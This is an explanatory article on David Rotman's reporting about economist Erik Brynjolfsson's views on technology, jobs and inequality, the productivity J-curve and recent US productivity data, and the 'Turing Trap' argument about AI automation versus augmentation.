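# David Rotman's coverage of Erik Brynjolfsson, from The Second Machine Age to the Turing Trap

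## The 2013 claim that technology was destroying jobs

David Rotman is a science and business journalist and editor at large of MIT Technology Review, the magazine of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He joined it in January 1998 to cover nanotechnology and was its editor from 2005 to 2018. Erik Brynjolfsson is an economist who studies how computers affect firms and workers. He taught at MIT's Sloan School of Management until 2020, when he moved to Stanford University, where he directs the Digital Economy Lab. Rotman has reported on Brynjolfsson's work since 2013. In that time, Brynjolfsson has gone from warning that computers were destroying jobs to being quite optimistic about artificial intelligence (AI).

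Brynjolfsson and his critics use a few terms from economics. Labour productivity is the value of what workers produce per hour. When it rises, a country can make more with the same amount of work or make the same amount with less work, and much of the dispute is about which happened. Median income is the income of the middle household, with half of all households earning more and half earning less. A few very rich households can raise the average without changing the median. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, changes many industries and prompts further inventions in each. Brynjolfsson considers computers one, so he expects them to affect nearly every kind of job.

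### The great decoupling

Brynjolfsson and his MIT colleague Andrew McAfee first made their case in a short book, *Race Against the Machine* (2011). Much of it is about how quickly technology was advancing. In an extract published with WBUR's radio interview with Brynjolfsson, *Can We Win The 'Race Against The Machine'?*, they recall that in 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane picked driving in traffic as a task computers could not take over. That year the best driverless vehicle in a US military contest covered less than eight miles of a 150-mile desert course. By October 2010 Google had cars that had driven more than 1,000 miles on American roads with no human involvement.

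To explain why such things were arriving all at once, Brynjolfsson and McAfee borrowed a story from the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The inventor of chess asks his emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. After 32 squares the emperor owes about 4 billion grains, roughly the yield of one large field. On the second half of the board the pile outgrows Mount Everest. Brynjolfsson and McAfee counted computing's doublings from 1958, when US statisticians began to record information technology as a category of investment, and assumed one every 18 months. Thirty-two doublings then take 48 years, so the second half begins in 2006. They admitted that nobody can date this precisely, and the result depends heavily on the doubling time, since 12 months gives 1990 and 24 months gives 2022. The 2006 date also fits the jobs data badly, because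 the break in employment that they wanted to explain came in 2000.

The central chart in Rotman's article, MIT Technology Review's *How Technology Is Destroying Jobs* (2013), plots US productivity and total US employment. The two rise together for decades after the Second World War. From 2000 productivity keeps rising while employment weakens, and by 2011 there is a wide gap, which Brynjolfsson and McAfee call the "great decoupling". A second chart shows gross domestic product rising steeply while median income fails to follow.

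Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought the charts showed cause and effect. They argued that in the post-war decades, businesses that got more value from each worker made the country richer, and the extra spending created more jobs, but that after 2000 this no longer led to job growth because technology was destroying jobs faster than it created them. Brynjolfsson told Rotman he was confident that technology was behind both the healthy productivity growth and the weak job growth. Rotman also quoted W. Brian Arthur, a former Stanford economist, who agreed but attributed the change more to office software than to robots, with "digital processes talking to other digital processes" and fewer people in between.

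PRI (2013), the public radio network, reported the book's thesis as a prediction that later data could test, that the number of jobs would not increase even as the economy recovered. Brynjolfsson was more careful with Rotman, and said he was not ready to conclude that economic progress and employment had permanently diverged.

### Why two diverging lines do not identify a cause

Productivity is output divided by hours of work, so growth in hours equals growth in output minus growth in productivity. If productivity grows by 2% a year and output grows by 4%, employers need 2% more hours of work. If output grows by only 2%, they need no more hours. The arithmetic is the same whether output is weak because customers have stopped spending, orders have gone abroad, or firms have automated and demand has not kept up. A gap between the lines therefore means that output grew too slowly for employers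 to need more workers, but it does not show the reason.

The slowdown in job growth had many other possible causes. The dot-com boom peaked in 2000, so growth measured from that year looks weaker. A recession followed in 2001 and a far worse one in 2008. China joined the World Trade Organization at the end of 2001, and the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson have attributed about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese imports. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the baby boomers and many women entered paid work, which raised employment for reasons that had little to do with productivity. Once that inflow eased, job growth would have slowed even without computers. Productivity and employment had therefore risen together for so long partly by coincidence, and no special cause is needed to explain why they stopped.

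Better evidence would come from comparing industries or towns that computerised quickly with similar ones that did not. Even this would not establish the effect on total national employment, because people who lose work in one industry may find it in another.

The labour economists Rotman consulted made similar points. Richard Freeman of Harvard told him that "no one really knows", because it is very hard to separate the effect of technology from everything else that affects an economy. Freeman also doubted that technology could change enough industries fast enough to produce the recent job numbers.

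Autor, who works at MIT and has studied computers and jobs for much of his career, agreed that something had changed in 2000 but saw little evidence linking it to computers. His own research pointed to a change in the mix of jobs. Since at least the 1980s, computers had taken over bookkeeping, clerical work and repetitive factory tasks, most of which paid middle-class wages. Meanwhile, jobs grew at the top, in creative and problem-solving work, and at the bottom, among janitors, restaurant workers and home health aides. "Jobs can change a lot without there being huge changes in employment rates," he said.

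More fundamentally, Autor also doubted that US productivity had risen robustly over the previous decade, and productivity growth has been weak since about 2005. Without strong productivity growth there is no paradox, because a sluggish economy hires few people. He did not deny that the labour market was weak. In *How Technology Wrecks the Middle Class*, Autor and Dorn counted two million fewer US jobs than before the recession, four years after its official end.

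Lawrence Katz, also of Harvard, drew on history. Agriculture employed 41% of Americans in 1900 and 2% in 2000, manufacturing fell from 30% of employment after the war to around 10%, and people found other work. Katz knew of no case in which such shifts had reduced the number of jobs over an extended period, though he granted that retraining could take decades. His argument addresses the forecast, while Freeman's and Autor's address the explanation for what happened from 2000 to 2011. It assumes that the historical pattern will continue, and Katz told Rotman that whether digital machines would break it was "genuinely a question".

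### Kiva, Baxter and Watson

Rotman went to look at the machines. Kiva, a company near Boston that Amazon had bought for $775 million in 2012, made orange robots that fetch racks of goods for human packers. A warehouse with Kiva robots could handle up to four times as many orders as one without, where workers might spend 70% of their time walking. Kiva's founder, Mick Mountz, doubted that the robots had put many people out of work, since some of his customers were growing too fast to hire enough staff. He had earlier worked at Webvan, an online grocer that spent $120 to ship a $100 order and collapsed. He argued that cheaper handling makes such businesses possible. But Mountz had a commercial interest in defending the robots, and a visitor to a growing warehouse would not see any jobs lost at shops whose customers had switched to it.

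At Rethink Robotics, Rotman saw Baxter, a cheap two-armed robot for small factories. Its creator, Rodney Brooks, compared it to a builder's electric drill, which makes workers more productive without taking their jobs. When PBS asked Brynjolfsson and McAfee about Baxter, they admitted that more Baxters meant fewer factory jobs, and McAfee added that getting more from less was good news overall. Rethink closed in 2018, so Baxter's record doesn't settle whether such robots take factory jobs.

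Rotman worried more about IBM's Watson, which had beaten two champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. He thought it was far from matching a doctor's judgment, but could easily imagine it replacing many of the people still answering phones in call centres. IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022. The technical limits Rotman described are also out of date. He wrote that teaching a robot to recognise a chair remained largely intractable, and John Leonard, an MIT roboticist, told him that "the semiautonomous taxi will still have a driver." Waymo now runs driverless taxis in several American cities.

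Rotman's own conclusions were more cautious than his headline. He wrote that evidence of machines displacing workers on a large scale was "not all that easy" to find, partly because firms often use automation to make workers more efficient and then expand. He did not expect robots to replace most factory workers any time soon, though he thought clerical and some professional jobs were more exposed. He sided with Brynjolfsson and McAfee on inequality, finding their warning that technology was widening the gap between "the tech-savvy and everyone else" hard to ignore. He added that even a temporary transition would be extremely painful for many workers.

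### Bounty, spread and superstars

*The Second Machine Age* (2014), Brynjolfsson and McAfee's next book, also shifted its focus from the number of jobs to how the gains are divided. Its two main terms are "bounty", the growing volume, variety and quality of what technology provides at falling cost, and "spread", the growing gap between people in income, wealth and prospects. Brynjolfsson and McAfee expect digital technology to increase both, and see no economic law ensuring that bounty will make up for spread.

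They still worried about jobs, and in the book they explain more carefully how machines could cause lasting unemployment. Demand for a product may run out, so that making it more cheaply no longer sells enough extra units to keep its makers employed. Workers and firms may adapt more slowly than machines improve, so that people lose jobs again before they have recovered from earlier losses. Or a machine may do a job so cheaply that the market value of a person's labour falls below any wage they would accept. Katz's history is a fair reply to the first two possibilities but a weaker reply to the third, because farm labourers who left the land could still do physical and mental work that employers in factories and offices needed.

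Brynjolfsson and McAfee explained the very highest incomes using the theory of superstars, which the economist Sherwin Rosen published in 1981. Rosen observed that film, radio and television let the best performers reach everyone, which turned small differences in talent into huge differences in pay. Software has the same effect in business. A local tax adviser can serve only so many clients, but a tax program costs almost nothing to copy, and few people will buy the second-best program when the best is just as easy to get. Brynjolfsson, McAfee and Spence applied the idea to the world economy in *New World Order*, an article in *Foreign Affairs*. They expected a small elite with new ideas to do better than owners of ordinary labour or ordinary capital.

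Whether technology is the main cause of rising inequality is disputed. As New Statesman (2014) reported, the authors pointed out that over three decades inequality had grown faster in Sweden, Finland and Germany than in the United States, though from a much lower base. If countries with such different policies all moved the same way, a shared cause is plausible, and it could be technology or trade. In *The Robots Are Here and More Are Coming*, the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, objected that the book offered little direct evidence connecting technology to wage inequality or to the slow job growth of the 2000s. The critique's author feared that readers would come away thinking they were powerless to change either.

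In the book, Brynjolfsson and McAfee proposed ways for government to help. For the near term, they recommended better schools and better-paid teachers, support for start-ups, more public money for research and infrastructure, and easier immigration for skilled people. For a later period in which machines do far more of the work, they preferred a negative income tax to a basic income. Under a negative income tax, the state tops up low earnings, so people still gain from having a job, which Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought valuable for more than the pay.

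### Rotman's second and third articles

In *Technology and Inequality*, Rotman (2014) compared the superstar theory with a rival explanation from Thomas Piketty, the French economist who wrote *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*. Piketty had found that about 70% of the top 0.1% of American earners were corporate executives. He called them "supermanagers" and blamed much of their pay on lax corporate governance. Brynjolfsson told Rotman that technology was "the biggest factor" in the recent rise of inequality. The comparison between countries favours Piketty, at least for top incomes, because France and Britain had the same computers and internet as the United States, yet Rotman reports a less dramatic overall rise in inequality there.

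Autor thought the gap in skills among the other 99% was "a much bigger deal". Between 1979 and 2012, the difference in median earnings between men with a college degree and men with a high school diploma rose from $17,411 to $34,969. By then, his research with Daron Acemoglu, another MIT economist, also provided some of the evidence that the great decoupling chart lacked. It suggested that productivity growth was not accelerating and was not concentrated in the industries that used computers most, which is hard to reconcile with the view that fast-improving computers drove both lines on the chart.

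Rotman took a different view. He wrote that asking whether technology causes inequality was "the wrong question". He thought it better to ask how technology had changed the demand for skilled and unskilled workers, and how well schools, tax systems and labour protections were adapting. In his view, it made no sense to blame technology when it was the institutions that needed to change. His diagnosis differs somewhat from Brynjolfsson's, but their remedies are similar, since both start with education.

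Rotman's third article, *Who Will Own the Robots?*, appeared in the summer of 2015 and was darker in tone. Its summary line described "a jobs crisis" in which AI and other technologies "may be one culprit". In the last paragraph, Rotman wrote that robots and AI would "inevitably replace many jobs" and that the owners of the capital would benefit. He added that if ownership spread more widely, most people could use the machines to raise their earnings and leisure. In 2013 he had struggled to find large-scale displacement, and the job market had improved since. The Aspen Institute's *New Luddite Fears Are Misplaced* could point to a year in which the United States added 3 million jobs while new waves of robots went into service.

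### Jobs and incomes from 2013 to 2019

Official job counts provide a fairly clean test of the forecast that PRI reported, and they show it was wrong. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 132.6 million jobs in December 2000 and 135.6 million in May 2013, a rise of about 2% in more than twelve years. Over the next six and a half years, the economy added some 16 million jobs, reaching about 152 million in December 2019, and unemployment fell from around 7.5% to around 3.5%, the lowest in half a century.

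Employment had not fully recovered from its fall after 2000, though. Among people aged 25 to 54, a group that excludes most students and pensioners, the share in work rose from about 76% in 2013 to just over 80% in 2019, still below its peak of nearly 82% in 2000. Productivity also grew slowly in these years, and by the arithmetic above, slow productivity growth means that a given rise in output needs more workers. The recovery shows that American employers still needed people, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if automation did speed up.

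Median income took longer to recover. Fortune (2018) cited a Pew Research Center finding that median household income was largely unchanged between 2000 and 2016, which suggests that the pattern in the second of Brynjolfsson's charts continued for several years after he showed it to Rotman. By 2019 the Census Bureau's median had risen to $68,703, from between $57,000 and $59,000 in 2013 (in 2019 dollars; the bureau has two estimates for 2013 because it was changing its questions). The 2019 figure is probably nearly 3% too high, because the pandemic disrupted the survey, but it is still well above the previous peak of about $62,600 in 1999. The bureau's Gini index, which runs from 0 when all households have equal incomes to 1 when a single household has everything, was about 0.48 in both 2013 and 2019, so by this measure inequality stayed high but stopped growing much. Fortune also reported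 worse results for Silicon Valley, from a study by Chris Benner, whom Rotman had interviewed in 2014. It found that middle-class wages there had dropped by as much as 14% in two decades.

Brynjolfsson's emphasis changed as the data changed. In CityLab's *When the Machines Take Our Jobs, Will We Be Freed?* (2017), he said most manufacturing jobs were never coming back, but he talked about investing in new jobs in health care, education and creative work. Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026) reports that by August 2026 he saw "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction", though he expected AI to affect entry-level jobs.

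Rotman (2024) returned to the subject that January in an essay about an earlier scare. In December 1938 Karl Compton, then president of MIT, had written in the same magazine about the "Bogey of Technological Unemployment". Compton called such unemployment a myth for industry as a whole, because new technology created new industries and cheaper goods found more buyers, but he allowed that it could be a very serious problem for a town whose mill had shut. Rotman writes that, in the years of his own earlier articles, robots had eliminated many well-paid factory jobs in the Rust Belt and software was starting to threaten office work. By 2017, he writes, Compton's optimism clearly needed rethinking. According to the essay's summary line, however, Compton is "still right" that technical progress does not mean fewer jobs. The essay's evidence includes a calculation by Autor and his collaborators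 that 60% of American employment in 2018 was in types of job that did not exist before 1940.

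## The productivity J-curve and the delay before growth

Autor doubted in 2013 that US productivity growth was as strong as the great decoupling required, and the figures support him. US labour productivity grew 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, but only 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016. Rotman later described growth since about 2005 as dismal. Brynjolfsson came to accept the slowdown too, and moved from asking why growth no longer created jobs to asking why such impressive technology was producing so little growth.

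### The Solow paradox and four explanations

The economist Robert Solow had noticed something similar in 1987, remarking that one could "see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Faster productivity growth after 1995 at least partly resolved this "Solow paradox", but then growth slowed again. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2019), Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson compared four explanations for the second slowdown.

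One possibility is that the hopes were false. Nuclear power never became too cheap to meter, and AI had disappointed people before. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University and the best-known pessimist, regards the fast growth of 1995 to 2004 as a one-off and expects slow growth to continue. Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied that past growth is a poor guide to future growth. Since the war, one decade's labour productivity growth has explained less than 1% of the variation in the next decade's. This undermines Gordon's extrapolation but gives no reason to expect an upturn. To argue for one, they considered the effects of particular technologies. If driverless vehicles cut the number of American drivers from 3.5 million to 1.5 million, the economy could produce the same output with 120 million private-sector workers instead of 122 million. That would raise labour productivity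 by 1.7%, or 0.17% a year if spread over ten years.

Mismeasurement is another possible explanation for the slowdown, but several studies, including one by Syverson, found that the problem was too small to account for it. Although people spend hours on free apps that add little to gross domestic product (GDP), earlier inventions also brought benefits that statisticians missed.

A few firms might also be capturing the gains and wasting resources in the fight over them. Two of the most profitable early uses of AI were online ad targeting and automated trading, where one firm's gain is often another's loss. The gap between leading firms and average ones has widened. But a gain of a given size raises the average by the same amount however it is distributed, so this explanation requires a very large amount of waste.

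Brynjolfsson and colleagues favoured the remaining explanation, that firms take a long time to learn to use a general-purpose technology. About half of American factories still had no electricity in 1919, some thirty years after the shift to modern alternating current began. Owners at first used electricity as a cheaper way to drive the old machinery. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them rearrange the factory floor and run assembly lines. Firms were also slow to get the full benefit of computers, which peaked about seven years after an investment. Online shopping, which people hyped in the late 1990s, made up 0.2% of American retail sales in 1999 and was only approaching 10% nearly two decades later.

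These cases show that a long delay can come before a large gain. They are weaker evidence that AI will follow the same path, because historians call a technology general-purpose only once it has succeeded, which leaves out inventions that never produced a gain.

### How uncounted investment changes the figures

A delay would keep productivity growth low for a time. The J-curve hypothesis also holds that official figures understate productivity growth in the early years and overstate it later.

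The argument is about total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that measured increases in labour and capital do not explain. Economists calculate it by subtraction:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × growth in capital) − (labour's share of income × growth in labour)

Suppose output grows by 4%, capital by 6% and hours of work by 1.5%, and that capital earns a third of income and labour two thirds. Capital accounts for 2 points of the growth and labour for 1 point, which leaves 1 point for TFP. Labour productivity grows by 2.5%, which is 1.5 points more than TFP because workers have more equipment.

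The subtraction gives the wrong answer when firms build things that statisticians do not count. A firm that adopts AI has to redesign its procedures, retrain its staff and organise its data. Economists call the results intangible capital. Like a machine, it costs money and lasts for years, but official statistics mostly treat the cost as an ordinary expense. In the first draft of *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) explain the problem using the example of a firm that moves staff from making goods to reorganising the firm itself.

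In a hypothetical example of the effect, a firm has 100 workers who each make goods worth $100,000 a year. In years 2 and 3, 20 of them stop making goods and rebuild the firm's procedures around a new AI system. Their work creates an asset worth $4 million, which then brings in an extra $1 million a year for five years before it becomes obsolete. The firm's workforce and equipment stay the same throughout.

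| Year | Workers making goods | Output that statisticians count | Uncounted asset built | Measured TFP (year 1 = 100) | True TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $10m | none | 100 | 100 |
| 2 and 3 | 80 | $8m a year | $2m a year | 80 | 100 |
| 4 to 8 | 100 | $11m a year | none | 110 | 100 |
| 9 | 100 | $10m | none | 100 | 100 |

In years 2 and 3 the firm produces as much as before, but a fifth of its output is an asset that nobody records. It seems 20% less productive because it has the same workers and fewer goods to sell. From year 4 it seems 10% more productive than at the start, but the extra output comes from the asset. A statistician who counted the asset would find no change in TFP in any year. The firm gives up $4 million and gets back $5 million, a return of about 7% a year.

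The dip followed by the rise gives the curve its J shape. In a real economy, firms keep replacing old intangible capital, and once they build it about as fast as it wears out, the two errors cancel. Brynjolfsson and colleagues show that the error in TFP growth depends on the product of three quantities: the uncounted investment that accompanies each counted dollar, counted investment as a share of output, and the growth rate of investment minus that of the existing stock. If each counted dollar brings nine uncounted ones, investment is 2% of output, and it grows 5 percentage points faster than the stock, official figures understate TFP growth by 0.9 percentage points a year. When investment grows more slowly than the stock, official figures overstate TFP growth.

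Research spending brings plenty of intangible capital with it, but it barely distorts the productivity figures because firms have spent on research at a steady rate for decades. Software investment grew much faster and caused larger errors.

### What the estimate explains

The final version of *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) estimates that counting the intangible capital that goes with computer hardware and software would put US TFP 15.9% above the official figure at the end of 2017. This large correction depends on share prices. If investors value a firm at far more than its recorded assets, the method attributes the difference to intangible capital and the costs of installing new equipment. The draft assumed $10 of market value for every dollar of computer investment, a little below an earlier estimate of about $12 with a wide margin of error. The method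 works if investors judge firms correctly, but in a stock market bubble it would count the overvaluation as capital.

The correction also does not explain the slowdown that prompted it. In the draft, whose estimates differ somewhat from the final ones, official TFP growth fell from 1.63% a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40% in 2005–2017. Corrected growth fell by more, from 2.53% to 0.85%. Firms were building a lot of uncounted capital in both periods, so the correction raises growth in both and does not close the gap between them.

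AI investment was too small to have caused much of the slowdown either. According to the draft, explaining the weaker GDP growth of 2010 to 2017 would require $107 billion a year in uncounted investment, or 2.7 to 4.1 times companies' measured AI spending in 2016. Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered such a ratio plausible for 2017, but AI spending had been far smaller in earlier years. The J-curve is therefore more useful for forecasting AI's effects than for explaining the previous decade's slow growth.

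### Rotman's doubts about waiting

Rotman had another explanation for slow growth. In *Dear Silicon Valley: Forget Flying Cars, Give Us Economic Growth* (2016), he complained that Silicon Valley had neglected industries such as manufacturing and materials. If so, much of the new technology was of little use to firms in those industries, so they were not slow to adopt it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention a related risk in a footnote. If AI makes some products much cheaper but customers buy only slightly more of them, spending shifts towards industries where productivity grows slowly, which slows productivity growth overall.

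Rotman returned to the subject in *The Productivity Paradox* (2018), where he asked why brilliant AI was not bringing widespread growth. The article came out a few months before the first draft of the J-curve paper. In 2021, after the rapid development of covid-19 vaccines, he wrote *Are You Ready to Be a Techno-Optimist Again?* That June, Brynjolfsson and the economist Georgios Petropoulos answered in the same magazine with *The Coming Productivity Boom*, arguing that the economy was near the low point of the J-curve and that faster growth would follow.

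Rotman's fullest treatment, *How to Fine-Tune AI for Prosperity* (August 2024), opens with Syverson, who was watching the official productivity figures for early signs of AI. He expected any effect so far to be small, but hoped that over several years AI could help end a two-decade slump. Rotman contrasted this with a much lower forecast from Acemoglu, who expected AI to raise TFP by only about 0.6% in total over ten years, or roughly 0.06% a year.

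In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the US economy, and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for a little under a quarter of those tasks within ten years. This gives 4.6% of the economy. He then multiplied that share by an average cost saving of about 14% per task, which gives a little over 0.6%.

The result depends on those inputs, which describe AI as it was around 2023. If AI can profitably do four times as many tasks, the gain is four times as large. The calculation also leaves out new products and faster scientific research, which matter most to people who see AI as a general-purpose technology. Acemoglu's number is a reasonable estimate of what firms would gain by using the AI of 2023 to do existing work more cheaply. It is less useful for estimating what they might gain by reorganising around better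 AI, which is the gain expected under the J-curve.

Rotman thought AI could lead to a boom, but only if companies changed course and developed it for the parts of the economy that most needed help. This differs from a simple reading of the J-curve, in which the gains arrive once firms have finished reorganising. His view is still compatible with the model, which shows how uncounted investment distorts the statistics but doesn't guarantee that the investment will be worth making. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues cite evidence that most attempts by firms to transform themselves on this scale fail.

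### The bet with Gordon and the upturn of 2025

Brynjolfsson bet Gordon that US labour productivity outside farming would grow by more than 1.8% a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. With more than three years to go, Brynjolfsson is slightly ahead, as growth has averaged roughly 2% a year. For Gordon to win, growth would have to average less than about 1.4% a year for the rest of the decade.

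If Brynjolfsson wins the bet, the result will count against Gordon's view that slow growth is permanent, but it will not show that AI caused the faster growth. The decade also includes the pandemic, and part of the growth came before many firms used generative AI. Labour productivity also rises when businesses buy more equipment, so a boom in data centre construction can help him win even if the centres' customers gain little.

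In February 2026, Brynjolfsson wrote in the *Financial Times* that the take-off was visible. Statisticians had just cut their estimate of the jobs US employers added in 2025 to 181,000, while output had kept growing. From these figures he estimated that productivity had risen about 2.7% that year, nearly double the average of the previous decade. He suggested that the economy was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve to the harvest, but said several more periods of strong growth would be needed to confirm a trend. The official GDP figure for the last quarter of 2025 was not yet out, and forecasters expected it to show growth of 3.7%. The San Francisco Fed's quarterly series *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) puts growth in business output that quarter at only 2.2%.

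Three months later, Carl Benedikt Frey, an Oxford economist who studies automation, argued against the optimists in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026). He compared the 1.8% growth in labour productivity reported for the last quarter of 2025 with a San Francisco Fed measure that adjusts for how hard firms work their staff and machines. That measure had risen by just 0.2% in a year.

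The comparison makes the optimists' case look weaker than it is. Frey describes the adjusted figure as labour productivity, but the San Francisco Fed's adjusted series measures total factor productivity (TFP), so it also leaves out what workers gain from better equipment. The bank's later figures for the same quarter show labour productivity growing at an annual rate of 2.3% and adjusted TFP at 0.3%. Working staff and machines harder explains only 0.7 points of that gap. The other 1.3 points come from additional capital and changes in the mix of workers, which did raise firms' output per hour.

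Frey attributes weak growth to what he calls the "verification tax". A spreadsheet does arithmetic reliably, but AI can be wrong in ways that look plausible, so an expert has to check its work. In a trial with experienced programmers, access to AI tools made them 19% slower, largely because of the time they spent prompting, waiting and correcting. Those tools date from early 2025 and have improved a great deal since, so the 19% is no longer a good guide. But experts still have to check AI's work wherever errors would have serious consequences, and this could keep the gains small even after firms have reorganised.

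More recent data are mixed. According to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% that quarter, but by only 0.3% in manufacturing, one of the industries Rotman had worried about. A single quarter is weak evidence of a trend. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports growth of 2.1% over the full year to the third quarter, compared with 1.3% from 2005 to 2016 and 2.8% during the computer boom.

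The San Francisco Fed's series ends one quarter earlier, but it allows a rough breakdown of where the growth came from. The figures below are averages of its four quarterly figures up to mid-2026.

| Source of labour productivity growth, year to mid-2026 | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| More capital per hour and changes in the mix of workers | 0.9 |
| Harder use of staff and machines | 1.5 |
| Adjusted TFP | −0.4 |
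| Total | 2.0 |

On these figures, firms got more from each hour by buying equipment and using what they had more intensively, while underlying efficiency fell slightly. The bank estimates that intensity from indirect evidence, and its quarterly figures are volatile, so the small fall may not be real. But the series shows no sign of the later rise in efficiency that the J-curve predicts.

### Telling a delayed gain from no gain

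The J-curve predicts weak TFP while firms are still investing, but Gordon and Acemoglu would expect weak TFP too. In the example above, the figures for years 2 and 3 would have been exactly the same if the firm's new procedures had turned out to be useless. Almost any short run of data could therefore fit the theory, because a weak year can be counted as investment and a strong one as the return on earlier investment.

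The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) used a statistical model to estimate the chance that the United States had moved into a period of fast growth. At the end of 2025, the chance was 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on adjusted TFP. The bank's economists found similarly mixed signals when they ran the same model on data only up to 1997, when a boom was already under way. This is a reason not to dismiss the possibility of a boom now, but it is weak evidence for one, because a single earlier boom cannot show how often mixed signals appear without a boom.

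The most useful national evidence will come when AI spending grows more slowly. Fewer workers will then be building uncounted assets and more of those assets will be in use, so measured TFP should rise strongly for several years. If investment levels off and adjusted TFP stays flat, the investment probably produced little benefit. A rise in measured TFP would still need careful interpretation, because under the J-curve official figures overstate growth in this phase. A gain as small as Acemoglu's 0.06% a year would be too small to detect in national data, which statisticians routinely revise by more than that.

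Comparing firms could give an answer sooner. Researchers would need to follow companies that adopted AI early and similar companies that did not, and record how much staff time each spent on retraining and reorganising. If the J-curve is right, the early adopters should first fall behind and then overtake the others, and those that reorganised most should gain the most. Researchers would also have to include companies that failed, because leaving them out would make the investment look better than it was. If AI takes as long to pay off as earlier computer systems did, a firm that began in 2023 would see its largest gains around 2030, just after the bet with Gordon ends.

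## The Turing Trap and the choice between replacing and assisting workers

Faster growth would not determine who receives the gains. In *The Turing Trap*, an essay for *Dædalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Brynjolfsson (2022) warned that AI researchers were putting too much effort into copying human abilities. If they succeeded, he argued, most people could end up with less income and too little power to do anything about it.

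Brynjolfsson distinguishes automation, in which a machine does a task that a person did before, from augmentation, in which a machine lets people do more or do things they could not do before. He expects both to raise productivity, but he thinks automation gives more of the gains to the machines' owners and augmentation gives more to workers.

### How imitation could become a trap

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine was intelligent by seeing if its answers to questions could pass for a person's. Brynjolfsson thinks the test gave researchers the wrong goal. Once a machine can do someone's task, an employer has little reason to pay that person much more than the machine costs. As machines match people at more tasks, wages fall for most workers, while people with rare talents or assets gain.

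Augmentation has the opposite effect in his account, because an employer will pay far more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel. Brynjolfsson believes that augmentation has mattered more for most of the past two centuries. He cites an estimate that a British building labourer earned 16 times the cost of subsistence in 1820 and 167 times in 2000. That rise doesn't show how much each effect contributed, though, because machines also replaced workers in those years. Bulldozers replaced gangs of men with shovels, and other machines replaced most hand weavers and farm workers. The cheaper cloth and food that resulted are part of the reason a labourer's wage now buys so much.

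The next step in the argument, about bargaining power, comes from incomplete-contracts theory. In Brookings' *The Turing Trap* (2022), a public conversation with the economist Anton Korinek, Brynjolfsson recalled working as a graduate student with Oliver Hart, one of the theory's founders. No contract can cover everything that might happen, so when something unforeseen comes up, whoever controls an asset the business needs can threaten to withhold it to get better pay and a say in decisions.

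A worker's knowledge can give her bargaining power. If only one engineer knows how to restart a production line, the factory's owner has to treat her well. The owner cannot buy the knowledge outright, because it stays in the engineer's head. But if the firm records what she does and trains a machine to do it, it owns the knowledge and can copy it. Brynjolfsson argues that when many firms do this, economic power moves from workers to a small number of owners.

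Brynjolfsson expects political power to follow. A government could tax a fully automated economy and share the proceeds, but people whose work nobody needed would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines. He compares this with free trade. Economists had proposed that countries open their markets and compensate the workers who lost out, but the winners gained influence and did not compensate them. He calls the result for AI the Turing Trap, an equilibrium in which people without power have no way to improve their position.

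This last step is the weakest. Most retired people in rich democracies do no paid work, yet they have defended their pensions well because they vote. Workers would be trapped only if concentrated wealth weakened elections as well as wages, and Brynjolfsson offers much less evidence for the effect on elections than for the effect on pay.

### Ancient Greece with every task automated

Brynjolfsson also argues that automation creates less value than augmentation. He imagines that Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek myth, built machines 3,500 years ago that did all the work of his fellow Greeks, from herding sheep and making pots to weaving tunics and repairing carts. The Greeks would have had endless leisure but still been much poorer and less healthy than people today, because free pots can improve a person's life only so much. Most of the value created since then has come from things that no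 ancient king could buy. In a more recent example, Amazon changed how people find and buy books, while robot cashiers in ordinary bookshops would have saved only a little money.

The thought experiment shows that invention is valuable, but not that people will do the work that inventions create. Machines that could do everything the Greeks did might also have designed better carts and then built them. Brynjolfsson's diagram shows a small area of tasks that machines could automate inside a much larger area of new tasks that people could do with machines' help. It has no area for new tasks that machines could do alone. If there are many such tasks, society could get most of the benefits of invention and still fall into the trap.

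### Why researchers, managers and governments favour automation

If augmentation is worth more, firms should choose it without encouragement. Brynjolfsson's answer is that three groups have reasons to prefer automation.

AI researchers like a clear target. A professor who asks students to build a machine that does something people already do knows the task is possible and useful, while a task nobody has done may be neither. Managers find it easier to replace a worker with a machine in an existing process than to redesign it, and they can measure the saving immediately. Labour is also the largest cost in most companies' budgets, and many investors like businesses that can grow without hiring.

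Taxes add to the incentive to replace workers. Brynjolfsson compares two firms that each use AI to earn $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and the other with none. Both pay corporate tax, but the first also pays payroll taxes, and its employees pay tax on their wages. In 1986 the United States set the same top tax rate for income from labour and capital, but by 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. Owners also pay no tax on a gain until they sell, and if they die first, their heirs never pay tax on it.

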